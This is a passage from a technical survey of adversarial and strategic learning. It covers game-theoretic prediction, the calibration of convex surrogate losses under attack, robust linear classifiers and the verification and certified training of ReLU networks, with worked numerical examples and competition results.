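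Their proof of global optimality also has a gap. It assumes that every point satisfying the first-order (KKT) conditions is a global minimum, but in the insurer's example w ≈ −2.12 satisfies them and has the highest loss of all. A global minimum must also satisfy a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix, which the 2022 paper includes. In the experiments on real data, the solver's loss was within 0.01% of the cone program's.

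Bishop and colleagues report that modelling the customer's aim halved the mean squared error in some of their experiments. But the method is narrow, as a reviewer noted in the comments NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper. It needs squared losses on both sides and a known target z for every training example. It also lets customers change any feature by any amount, including those an insurer could easily check.

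### Who moves first

The insurer's problem is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) introduced the general version for prediction, with the learner as leader and the party that generates the data as follower. Wei and colleagues trace this line of work on spam filtering back to Dalvi and others (2004), whose learner adjusts its filter to account for a spammer's best response to the original filter.

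The general game is a bilevel problem, as poisoning is, but the attacker now solves the inner problem. If both players' losses are convex, standard methods find local optima, which may be much worse than the global one. In some repeated games, even finding a local optimum takes a lot of computation. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria* (2025) studies a leader whose opponent uses a learning algorithm. It gives a method that reaches accuracy ε in time exponential in 1/ε, and proves that this exponential dependence is unavoidable.

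Many companies keep their filters secret, so the attacker may have to choose without seeing the learner's choice. The natural solution is then a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices at which neither player could do better by changing only its own. The learner's part is easier, because the learner minimises its loss with the data held fixed, which is a convex problem if ℓ is convex in θ.

There may be several equilibria, and the prediction can be wrong if the two players act on different ones. In the insurer's example with x = 1, one equilibrium is w = 1.5 with a report of 2/3, and another is w = 3 with a report of 1/3. If the insurer chooses w = 3 while the customer expects 1.5 and reports 2/3, the prediction is 2, twice the true cost.

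Suppose the learner chooses a number θ to minimise a(θ, δ), while the attacker chooses a number δ to minimise b(θ, δ). There is at most one equilibrium if, everywhere,

a_θθ > 0 and a_θθ b_δδ > ((a_θδ + b_δθ)/2)²,

where subscripts denote second derivatives. In words, the curvature of each player's cost in its own variable must outweigh the players' combined influence on each other's slopes. For pure opponents b = −a, so the two influences cancel, and it is enough that the loss curves upwards in θ and downwards in δ. Otherwise, the players may need penalties that add curvature. If the insurer adds 0.1w² to its loss, only one equilibrium remains, at w ≈ 1.09.

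In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) identify conditions under which a prediction game has a unique equilibrium and derive algorithms that find it. They apply the approach to logistic regression and the support vector machine, and test both on spam.

A learner who can commit first does at least as well as in any equilibrium, provided the attacker has a unique best response. With the penalty, the insurer's total cost is 0.138 at the equilibrium, and the insurer can reduce it to 0.133 by committing to w ≈ 0.99.

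### Applicants who want to be accepted

In *strategic classification*, people alter their features to obtain a favourable decision, such as a loan. Suppose acceptance is worth G to every applicant and each unit of change costs c, so nobody changes their features by more than r = G/c. The learner accepts applicants whose score w·x is at least zero. An applicant can raise the score by up to r‖w‖*, so the learner accepts everyone whose original features x satisfy w·x + r‖w‖* ≥ 0.

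Training with the ordinary hinge loss on the altered features works badly. Applicants who have to change stop as soon as their score reaches zero, so their hinge loss is exactly 1 whether they started just below the boundary or at the limit of their reach. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, warn that this can make the margin meaningless. They replace the loss with a *strategic hinge*, which measures the margin in a way that accounts for the response. In this setting it is

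max(0, 1 − y(w·x + r‖w‖*)).

As with the robust hinge loss, convexity depends on the sign of the norm term. The strategic hinge loss is convex in w for unqualified applicants (y = −1) but not for qualified ones (y = +1), whose changes help the learner.

In this simple case the learner can avoid the problem by training an ordinary classifier on unaltered data, which is a convex optimization problem, and then raising the acceptance threshold by r‖w‖*. The applicants who can reach the new threshold are exactly those who would have passed the old one without altering their features, so the error rate doesn't change. But qualified applicants just above the old threshold now have to alter their features to be accepted. The method also requires all applicants to be able to alter their features by up to the same distance r.

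The strategic loss itself is convex if only the people whose changes hurt the learner respond. Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, study a problem of this kind, in which spammers react to the filter and honest senders do not. Suppose a spammer gains w·x̂, the score of the altered message, and pays (c/2)‖x̂ − x‖₂². The best change is w/c, which raises the score by ‖w‖₂²/c, and the hinge loss becomes

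max(0, 1 + w·x + ‖w‖₂²/c).

This is convex in w, and so is the ordinary hinge loss on the honest messages. The same holds for any convex cost that scales as a fixed power p > 1 of the size of the change, because the increase in the score is then p/(p − 1) times the cost's convex conjugate. The learner in this setting sees only the altered messages, not the originals or the spammers' costs.

### When the cost function does the work

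Hardt and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, obtain an efficient algorithm without any convex loss. It needs a *separable* cost, which *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) writes as

cost of moving from x to x′ = max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)).

An applicant who values acceptance at G is willing to move from x to an accepted point x′ if c₂(x′) is less than c₁(x) + G. The learner therefore accepts the applicant exactly when c₁(x) + G exceeds the smallest value of c₂ among the accepted points. This means that any classifier the learner announces acts as a threshold on c₁(x). The learner can sort the training examples by c₁ and try every threshold, which minimises even the 0-1 loss efficiently.

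This efficiency comes from having fewer classifiers to choose from. If the cost is max(0, a·(x′ − x)) for some vector a, every change perpendicular to a has zero cost, so applicants can fake everything about themselves except a·x. If a·x is a weak predictor of who will repay a loan, even the best classifier will predict repayment poorly.

The method extends to costs that are the minimum of k separable costs, as when applicants have k ways to improve their features and use the cheapest. The learner must choose k thresholds, and an applicant gets in by passing any of them. With n examples, trying all combinations takes on the order of nᵏ steps. Hardt and colleagues point out that every cost on a finite set of inputs has this form, but k may grow with the number of possible inputs. The algorithm may then need a very large training set, and they prove that no method can avoid this for costs in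 general. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) extends the efficient case to several groups of applicants with different separable costs, under an additional condition on how those costs relate.

### When the whole population responds

A learner may know how deploying a model shifts the population even if it doesn't know each person's aims. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data after the learner deploys θ. The *performative risk* is the average loss of θ on D(θ). The insurer's game is a special case, so the performative risk need not be convex.

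Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give conditions under which it is. Suppose the loss has curvature of at least μ in θ, and its gradient in θ changes by at most β per unit of movement of a data point. Suppose also that D(θ) moves by a Wasserstein distance of at most ε per unit of change in θ. The remaining assumption is that, for any fixed model, the average loss on D(θ) is a convex function of the deployed θ. The performative risk then has curvature of at least

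μ − 2εβ,

so it is convex if ε is at most μ/(2β).

The formula holds because θ affects the risk both directly through the loss, which contributes curvature of at least μ, and indirectly through the data, which contributes non-negative curvature by assumption. The interaction between these two effects appears twice and subtracts at most εβ each time. If the loss is strongly convex, the risk therefore remains convex when the population responds weakly enough.

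The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Let the loss be ½(θ − z)², so that μ = β = 1, and let deployment shift every data point z by εθ. The risk then has curvature (1 − ε)², which is never negative. With ε = 0.6, the curvature is 0.16, while the general bound gives −0.2.

Many learners retrain on the latest data without trying to predict the response. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) relaxes the requirement of strong convexity at every data point and obtains a weaker form of convexity at the same threshold for ε, provided the optimal model is performatively stable.

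That proviso is restrictive, because a stable model is often not optimal. The insurer with a penalty on its weights has a stable model at w ≈ 1.09 but does best at w ≈ 0.99. Retraining may also fail to converge. Without the penalty, an insurer that fits each year's model to the previous year's forms replaces w with 1 + w²/4.5. Starting from w = 1, this gives 1.22, then 1.33, and approaches 1.5. If w exceeds 3, customers shade their answers so much that w grows without limit.

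## What a convex surrogate loss gives up

A spam filter's operator wants few errors, but the efficient training methods described so far mostly minimise the hinge, logistic or squared loss. When there is an attacker, the operator wants a low *robust error*, the share of messages on which some allowed change causes a wrong prediction.

A low robust hinge loss guarantees a low robust error, because the loss is at least 1 on every message where an attack can succeed. If the average loss is 0.1, attacks can succeed on at most 10% of messages. But the classifier may still be far from the best one available, which might have a robust error of 1%.

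### Calibration and consistency

A surrogate loss is *consistent* for a class of models if, whatever the data distribution, driving the average surrogate loss to its minimum over the class also drives the error to its minimum. *Calibration* is the corresponding requirement at a single input. Let p be the probability that the input's label is +1, and let L(m) be the loss at margin m. A score of s then has the average loss

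pL(s) + (1 − p)L(−s).

The loss is calibrated if, at every input and for every p, any score whose average loss is close enough to the minimum also has an error probability close to the lowest possible.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) restates a theorem of Bartlett and colleagues (2006) that, without an attacker, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. The hinge and logistic losses both meet this condition. The theorem assumes that the model can give any score to any input. Under this assumption, the excess error for the hinge loss is at most the excess loss. For losses that curve, such as the logistic loss, the best possible bound on the excess error is of the order of the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.01 can accompany an excess error of order 0.1.

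### When both labels are equally likely

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, showed that convex losses stop being calibrated under attack. They considered linear models whose weight vector has ℓ2 length 1, and ℓ2 attacks of radius ε, so an attack succeeds whenever the margin is at most ε.

Take an input with p = ½. If its score is between −ε and ε, the attacker can cause an error whichever label the input has, so the robust error is 1. If the score is outside this band, the attacker fails for one of the two labels, and the robust error is ½. The learner should therefore keep the score out of the band. But for any convex loss,

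½L(s) + ½L(−s) ≥ L(0),

so a score of 0, in the middle of the band, minimises the average loss. The table shows this for ε = 0.1. The ramp loss in the last column is 1 for margins below 0 and falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of 0.5.

| Score | Robust error | Hinge | Logistic | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.5 | ½ | 1 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| 1 | ½ | 1 | 0.81 | 0.5 |

The hinge loss is the same for all three scores, and the logistic loss is lowest at the worst one. Building the attack into the loss does not help, because with weights of length 1, the robust hinge loss is the ordinary hinge loss shifted by ε, so it is still convex.

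*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) extended the negative result to generalised linear models and to networks with one hidden layer, including the case where the learner minimises a convex loss at the attacker's worst input. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) proved the negative result under a weaker definition of calibration and for the class of all measurable functions.

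These results allow p to be arbitrarily close to ½. If instead every input has |2p − 1| ≥ ξ for some ξ > 0, the hinge loss is calibrated for linear models. For a score s between −1 and 1, the average hinge loss is 1 − (2p − 1)s, which is lowest at one end of the available range. The average logistic loss is lowest at s = log(p/(1 − p)), which lies outside the band only if |2p − 1| > tanh(ε/2). For ε = 0.1, this minimizer falls inside the band for inputs with p between about 0.475 and 0.525.

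### Shifted non-convex losses

Bao and colleagues suggest bounded losses instead. Under some regularity conditions, a bounded loss that never increases with the margin is calibrated for these linear models exactly when

L(ε) + L(−ε) > L(s) + L(−s) for every s above ε and up to 1.

The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^m) fails this test because L(s) + L(−s) is always 1. It passes if shifted to the right by any positive amount. A ramp loss passes if it starts to fall at a margin between −ε and ε.

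They tested these losses on two synthetic data sets, each with two features. In the first, each class is a Gaussian cloud. In the second, the clouds are wider, and positive examples in a strip near the boundary have their labels flipped. With the ramp and sigmoid losses, the robust error approached the optimum on both data sets. The hinge loss came close on the first but not on the second, and the logistic loss failed on both. Its failure on the first is odd because, by symmetry, the weights that minimise the expected logistic loss there are also the most robust. Slow training may be the cause.

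On nine pairs of handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, the average robust errors were 10.3% for the ramp, 11.4% for the hinge, 13.0% for the sigmoid and 28.6% for the logistic loss. Bao and colleagues conclude that the non-convex losses did better, but the sigmoid did worse than the hinge on seven of the nine pairs. The ramp also fails their own test for calibration, which requires a shift between 0.9 and 1.1. They shifted it by 0.5, so it starts to fall at a margin of −0.5. Calibration therefore explains these results poorly.

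### Why calibration is not enough

Bao and colleagues originally claimed that calibrated losses are consistent, but withdrew the claim after Awasthi and colleagues found a counterexample. No continuous loss that depends only on the margin, convex or not, is consistent for linear models with a weight vector of length 1. In one test, inputs lay on a circle and a quarter of them had noisy labels. The hinge, logistic, ramp and sigmoid losses all led to a robust error of about 0.526, when the best possible was 0.500.

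Another of their tests shows what goes wrong. The positive examples are spread evenly along the line segment from (0.109, 0) to (0.109, 0.994), the negative examples are their reflections through the origin, and ε = 0.1. The weights (1, 0) give every example a margin of 0.109, which exceeds ε, so no attack succeeds.

The hinge loss leads to a different classifier. With weights of length 1, no margin here is above 1, so the loss never reaches its flat part. Minimising it therefore means maximising the average margin, and the best weights point towards the average positive example, (0.109, 0.497). Attacks on this classifier succeed on 7% to 8% of the examples, and the logistic, sigmoid and shifted ramp losses do about equally badly.

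Every label in this example is certain, so the hinge loss is calibrated. But calibration is defined separately for each input, and the best weights for a single input point straight at it, whereas a linear model has to use the same weights for every input. Minimizing a narrower ramp, which reaches zero at a margin between 0.1 and 0.109, did produce the perfect classifier.

### When a convex loss is enough

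The learner can also solve the last example with a convex loss by dropping the restriction on the length of the weights. The weights (112, 0) have a robust hinge loss of zero on every example, since 112 × 0.109 − 112 × 0.1 is just above 1. In general, if some linear classifier withstands every attack with a positive margin, scaling up its weights reduces the robust hinge loss to zero. Minimising that loss then gives a classifier with no robust errors. The restriction does not suit convex training, because the vectors of length 1 form a sphere, which is not a convex set.

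For data that no linear classifier separates robustly, more flexible models help some losses but not others. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, let the model be any measurable function. They prove that a loss is then consistent under attack exactly when some score s satisfies

½L(s) + ½L(−s) < L(0).

The ramp in the table and the shifted sigmoid qualify, but no convex loss does. This is compatible with the negative result of Awasthi and colleagues, which applies only to linear models.

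The counterexample for convex losses is artificial. Both classes have the same uniform distribution on a ball, and the attacker can move any point of the ball to any other. Always predicting the same class gives a robust error of ½. A model with a score of 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else has a robust error of 1, because the attacker can always cause an error. But its worst-case loss is L(−1/n), which approaches the minimum worst-case loss, L(0), as n grows.

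*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) identifies which distributions cause this problem. If the data have a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker is also consistent under attack exactly when the optimal robust classifier is "unique up to degeneracy". Uniqueness up to degeneracy means that if two classifiers are optimal, so is every classifier that matches them wherever they agree.

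For example, suppose the two classes are equally common and have Gaussian distributions with equal variance and means −1 and 1. If ε is below 1, the optimal robust classifier is unique in this sense and convex losses are consistent. If ε is above 1, the attacker is so strong that no classifier has a robust error below ½. Always predicting the same class achieves ½, whichever class it is, but any threshold between these two extremes, including 0, has a higher error, so uniqueness fails.

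Convex losses are also consistent if the two classes are always more than 2ε apart. However, for at least one distribution, uniqueness fails at every positive ε even though the optimal classifier without an attacker is unique. Frank describes the general conditions for uniqueness as an open problem. The 2025 paper adds rates of convergence, showing that the excess robust error is at most proportional to the excess loss under a condition that keeps the label probabilities away from ½ after an optimal attack.

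### One extreme example

Convex losses have another weakness, unrelated to attacks on inputs. A single example with a low enough margin can outweigh all the others, because a convex loss that isn't constant is unbounded. If the loss has slope −a at some margin, with a > 0, convexity makes it grow by at least a for each unit the margin falls below that point.

Suppose 99 examples have x = 1 and y = 1, one has x = 100 and y = −100, and the model predicts wx. The squared loss is lowest at w ≈ −0.98, where the model gets the sign wrong on all 99 ordinary examples. The absolute loss, |y − wx|, does no better here, although statisticians often recommend it because it is less sensitive to outliers. Its total is 99|1 − w| + 100|1 + w|, which is lowest at w = −1. The absolute loss reduces the influence of an extreme output, but not necessarily that of an extreme input, which multiplies the slope of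 the loss.

Capping the squared loss at 1 solves the problem, because the total loss is then 1 at w = 1 and 99 at w = −1. But it makes training harder, because the capped loss has a local minimum at w = −1 and is flat at w = −0.5, where a gradient search would get stuck. The outlier filters and robust gradients used against poisoning avoid this by keeping the convex loss and removing suspicious examples.

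### Random errors in the labels

Extreme inputs aren't necessary. Bao and colleagues cite a result of Long and Servedio (2010) that no convex loss is robust to label noise, even when each label is flipped independently with the same probability. A small data set in the style of their proof shows how this happens. All four messages have the label +1:

| Message | Features | Margin at w = (1, 9.8) |
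|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0.02, 0.1) | 1 |
| C, two copies | (0.02, −0.02) | −0.18 |

Without noise, w = (50, 0) has zero hinge loss and classifies every message correctly. Suppose the learner sees many copies of each message, with 10% of the labels flipped. Every flipped copy of A then has a loss of 1 + w₁, which penalizes a large first weight. The expected hinge loss is lowest at w = (1, 9.8), which misclassifies both copies of C. Its error rate on the noisy labels is 50%, compared with 10% for (1, 0). So for linear models, the hinge loss can be far from consistent even without an attacker.

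The impossibility result requires the loss to level off at large margins, as the hinge and logistic losses do. It therefore doesn't apply to the linear loss 1 − m, which is also convex. If a fraction q of the labels is flipped, the expected linear loss is 1 − (1 − 2q)m, so if the length of w is limited, the best weights are the same for every q below ½. In this example they classify all four messages correctly. But minimising the linear loss means maximising the average margin, which is what made the hinge loss fail on the two line segments.

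### Learning robust linear classifiers from noisy labels

A learner can also aim directly for a low robust error. In learning theory, the set of inputs that a linear classifier assigns to one class is called a *halfspace*. If some halfspace withstands every attack on the training data, the learner can find one by looking for weights with

yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 + ε‖w‖* for every example i.

These constraints are convex. Under ℓ∞ or ℓ1 attacks the problem is a linear program, and under ℓ2 attacks it is a second-order cone program.

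When labels are noisy, there may be no weights that satisfy all the constraints, and minimising the number of violations is NP-hard in general. The problem is more tractable when the noise is random. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) gives an efficient algorithm for this case that works for any ℓp attack.

In the *agnostic* setting, the labels can be wrong in any pattern, and the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best halfspace. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) studies learners that must output a halfspace. It gives an algorithm and a nearly matching hardness result, which together show that learning is harder under ℓ∞ attacks than under ℓp attacks with 2 ≤ p < ∞. The extra difficulty comes from training, since the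 worst attack on a known linear classifier is as easy to compute for ℓ∞ as for ℓ2.

### A convex approximation to a bounded loss

For regression with outliers, a learner can try to approximate a bounded loss by a convex problem. The capped squared loss of a residual r can be written as

min(1, r²) = the minimum over a between 0 and 1 of ar² + (1 − a).

The example's weight, a, is 1 for a small residual and 0 for a large one, so ignoring an outlier adds a fixed 1 to the loss. With the weights fixed, finding the model is an ordinary weighted least-squares problem.

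The hard part is choosing the weights a. For each model, the total loss is linear in a, so the lowest total over all models is a minimum of linear functions, which is concave. The learner has to minimise this concave function over a box, which is equivalent to maximising a convex function. Many attacks are hard to compute because they involve the same kind of problem.

In 2012, Yu, Aslan and Schuurmans proposed a polynomial-time method that relaxes such a problem to a convex one. *Convex Latent Modeling* (Aslan, 2017) presents the method as a response to the standard robust estimators in statistics, which are intractable, and to those from machine learning, which are robust only under unrealistic assumptions. The relaxed estimator no longer minimises the bounded loss exactly, but it keeps nontrivial guarantees of robustness and consistency. The relaxation's optimal value is a lower bound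 on the best possible bounded loss, so the learner can compare it with the final model's loss to see how much the approximation could have increased that loss.

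## Neural networks

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a non-linear function, most often the *ReLU*, max(0, z). Cross-entropy is convex in the network's outputs but not in the weights, because the weights of successive layers multiply each other.

A neural network's loss can be non-convex in its weights simply because its hidden units can be reordered. Suppose the correct output for every input x is |x|, and the network computes max(0, ux) + max(0, vx). The weights (u, v) = (1, −1) fit perfectly, and so do (−1, 1), which only swap the two units. At their midpoint, (0, 0), the network always outputs 0, so the loss is higher there than at either end.

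The loss is not concave in the input either, so the attacker can also get stuck at a poor local optimum. Most networks have this problem for every class, though networks that are convex in the input avoid it for one.

### Checking a finished network

*Verification* means deciding whether any input in the attack set makes a given network produce a wrong output. In their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

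A direct way to see this is to build a network that encodes a logic puzzle. In the problem 3-SAT, each variable is true (1) or false (0), and every clause, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", must hold. The network has one hidden unit for this clause,

max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃),

which is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. The attacker can also choose fractions, so the network has two more units for each variable, which compute max(0, xᵢ) − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1). This difference is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. One output adds up the failed clauses and another adds up the fractions. An attacker who can make both outputs zero has solved the puzzle.

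*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a test set of 100 networks of this size and kind. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the organisers know which, so they can detect verifiers that give wrong answers.

### What adversarial training does not guarantee

Most learners who want a robust network use *adversarial training*. For each batch of examples, the attacker takes several gradient steps on the inputs to increase the loss, projecting them back into the attack set after each step. The learner then uses the resulting inputs to take a gradient step on the weights.

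The guarantee for training with an attack oracle requires a loss that is convex in θ and a bound on the oracle's error. Adversarial training of neural networks meets neither condition. The attack may miss the worst input, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the robust loss, and the weights may end up at a poor local optimum.

A learner might settle for a local solution, a pair of weights and attacks at which neither side can gain more than a small amount ε, to first order, by changing its own choice. In ordinary minimisation of a smooth function, gradient descent finds such a point in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, because each step lowers the loss and the loss is bounded below. With two opponents, no such quantity has to fall at every step, and the weights and attacks can cycle.

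*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proved that approximate local solutions always exist if ε is large enough, but that finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The hardest problems in it include computing a Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them.

Their hardness proof links the two players' constraints, so that one player's choice restricts the other's. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that if the players face different linked constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even when the objective is linear in each player's variables. With the same objective but separate convex constraints, the problem would be easy to solve.

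In adversarial training, the constraints are separate because the attacker's budget doesn't depend on the weights. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, settled this case by proving that min-max optimization is PPAD-hard even when every variable ranges freely between 0 and 1. Their theorem rules out an efficient method that works for every smooth loss, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently. Because it covers smooth functions in general, it leaves open whether the losses of real networks are among the hard cases.

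### A guarantee under strong assumptions

Some networks and data sets do allow a proof. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora study networks with one hidden layer of any width. The hidden units compute max(cz, z) for some c between 0 and 1, so their slope is never zero. The learner trains only the hidden layer and keeps the output weights at their random initial values.

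Mianjy and Arora also change the attack. The usual attacker increases the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), whose slope nearly vanishes when the network classifies an input correctly by a large margin m. At m = 10 the slope's magnitude is about 0.00005, so a gradient attack hardly changes the input. Their attacker instead increases −log(1 + e^m), whose slope has a magnitude of almost 1 at the same margin. Both functions decrease as the margin increases, so the worst input is the same for both.

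The theorem assumes that some linear classifier separates the data with a margin γ larger than the attack radius ν. Training then takes on the order of 1/((γ − ν)²ε²) steps to reduce the robust error to order ε. This error counts only attacks that push the score past zero by at least a small amount β, which can be made arbitrarily small by starting with small enough output weights.

The separability assumption removes the main reason for using a network. On such data, a learner could obtain a perfect robust classifier by minimising the robust hinge loss of a linear classifier, which is a convex problem. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that the data do not require a non-linear network. Their result matters because earlier proofs required very wide networks and assumed that the attacker always finds the worst input.

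### Relaxing each ReLU

Wong and Kolter (2018) trained networks to minimize an upper bound on the loss an attack can cause, instead of training them on adversarial examples. They computed the bound using a convex relaxation of each ReLU.

Suppose the attacker can move a ReLU's input z anywhere between −1 and 2. The graph of the true output a = max(0, z) runs from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (2, 2). The smallest convex set that contains this graph is the triangle with those three corners:

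a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ ⅔(z + 1).

At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to ⅔. If the attacker cannot change the sign of z, the ReLU is linear over the whole range and needs no relaxation.

Replacing the graph of each ReLU with a triangle turns the search for the lowest possible margin over a rival class under an ℓ∞ attack into a linear program. This relaxation is exact for a single ReLU, because a linear function on a triangle reaches its maximum and minimum at corners, and all three corners lie on the ReLU's graph. The error comes from relaxing several ReLUs separately.

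For example, suppose two hidden units both compute max(0, z), and the network outputs the first minus the second. The true output is always 0, but in the relaxation the attacker can choose z = 0, set the first unit to ⅔ and leave the second at 0, so the upper bound is ⅔.

Solving a linear program for every example and every rival would make training very slow. Wong and Kolter use the dual problem, in which every permitted choice of the dual variables gives a valid bound. In the example, the dual amounts to choosing a line a ≥ sz below the second ReLU, with a slope s between 0 and 1. The output is then at most

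⅔(z + 1) − sz = ⅔ + (⅔ − s)z.

Over the range of z, this bound is 2 for s = 0, 1 for s = 1 and ⅔ for s = ⅔, which matches the linear program. Wong and Kolter always give the lower line the same slope as the upper one, so they can compute the bound without a solver, in one backward pass through the network much like the pass that computes gradients.

The method also needs the range of every ReLU's input. In the first layer, the dual-norm formula gives this range exactly. In later layers, the learner applies the same bound to each unit in turn, so any looseness accumulates with depth.

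The learner puts the margin bounds into the cross-entropy and trains the weights by gradient descent. This gives a certificate, but training is still not convex, as Bai, Gautam and colleagues point out in *Practical Convex Formulations of One-hidden-layer Neural Network Adversarial Training*.

### A limit on these relaxations

Better slopes can tighten the bound only as far as the linear program's own value, which in the example is ⅔ instead of 0. Salman and colleagues (2019) showed that this limit, which they called a convex relaxation barrier, applies to a large family of methods that relax the network one layer at a time and treat each ReLU separately. They solved the linear programs exactly for networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between the bounds that are faster to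 compute and the best attacks.

Splitting the problem into cases overcomes the barrier. In the example, if z is at most 0, both units output 0, and if z is at least 0, both output z. The relaxation is exact in each case, so the bound falls from ⅔ to 0. A *branch-and-bound* verifier splits one ReLU at a time, bounds each case and discards the cases it has proved safe. Splitting k units can create 2^k cases, so the worst-case running time is exponential.

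### What verifiers can do

Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in both the 2025 and 2026 competitions combined branch and bound with fast linear bounds computed on graphics processors. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 11 submitted tools in 2026.

The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, the verifier used as a comparison for input-convex networks. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving safety in 1,982 and finding successful attacks in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the test sets.

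| Networks | Parameters | Input dimension | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Image classifiers, fully connected | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 84% |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are the largest networks in the table, but the attacker controls only five numbers, so a verifier can also split the range of the inputs. Verifiers have improved greatly on the collision-avoidance networks. In the original study, some of these problems took days and others never finished, whereas the time limit in 2026 was 116 seconds per problem.

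These percentages depend on which problems are in each test set. The competing teams voted on which sets to include in the main track, and some teams also proposed sets. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the set for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and removed images that a simple bound could certify. Ladner and colleagues also give results for six networks on full test sets of 10,000 images. These networks were trained with a method designed to make them easy to certify, and α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each image. Results for four of the six networks are below. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of photographs, and pixel values range from 0 to 1.

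| Data, ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The undecided images make it impossible to rank the first two networks. The true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one, so the wide network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

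A certificate also depends on the verifier having no bugs. The organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

### Making training convex

Even with verification, the training problem is still non-convex. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, Pilanci and Ergen (2020) found a convex program with the same optimal value.

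Let the network compute Σⱼ αⱼ max(0, uⱼ·x). A hidden unit is *active* on a training example if uⱼ·x ≥ 0, and its *activation pattern* is the set of training examples on which it is active. If the pattern is fixed, the unit's output is linear in uⱼ on every training example, so the learner can replace the product αⱼuⱼ, which caused the non-convexity, with a single vector.

The convex program has two vectors for each possible pattern i: vᵢ for units with positive output weights and wᵢ for units with negative ones. The prediction on example k is

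Σᵢ dᵢₖ xₖ·(vᵢ − wᵢ),

where dᵢₖ is 1 if pattern i includes example k and 0 if not. Linear constraints ensure that vᵢ and wᵢ really produce pattern i. The learner minimises a convex loss of these predictions plus λ Σ (‖vᵢ‖₂ + ‖wᵢ‖₂).

This penalty matches the usual squared penalty on the network's weights, (λ/2) Σ (‖uⱼ‖₂² + αⱼ²). Scaling uⱼ up and αⱼ down by the same factor does not change the network's output, and the squared penalty is lowest when ‖uⱼ‖₂ = |αⱼ|. Each unit's term then equals λ|αⱼ|‖uⱼ‖₂, which is λ times the norm of the combined vector. The two problems have the same optimal value if the network is wide enough, and n + 1 hidden units always suffice for n examples.

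To make the network robust, Bai and colleagues require that no ℓ∞ attack of radius ε can change any unit's pattern. By the dual-norm formula, this means

|vᵢ·xₖ| ≥ ε‖vᵢ‖₁

for every example k, with the sign that pattern i prescribes, and likewise for wᵢ. The network is then linear throughout the ball around each training example. With θₖ = Σᵢ dᵢₖ(vᵢ − wᵢ), its robust hinge loss on example k is

max(0, 1 − yₖ(xₖ·θₖ) + ε‖θₖ‖₁),

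as for a linear model, except that each example has its own weights.

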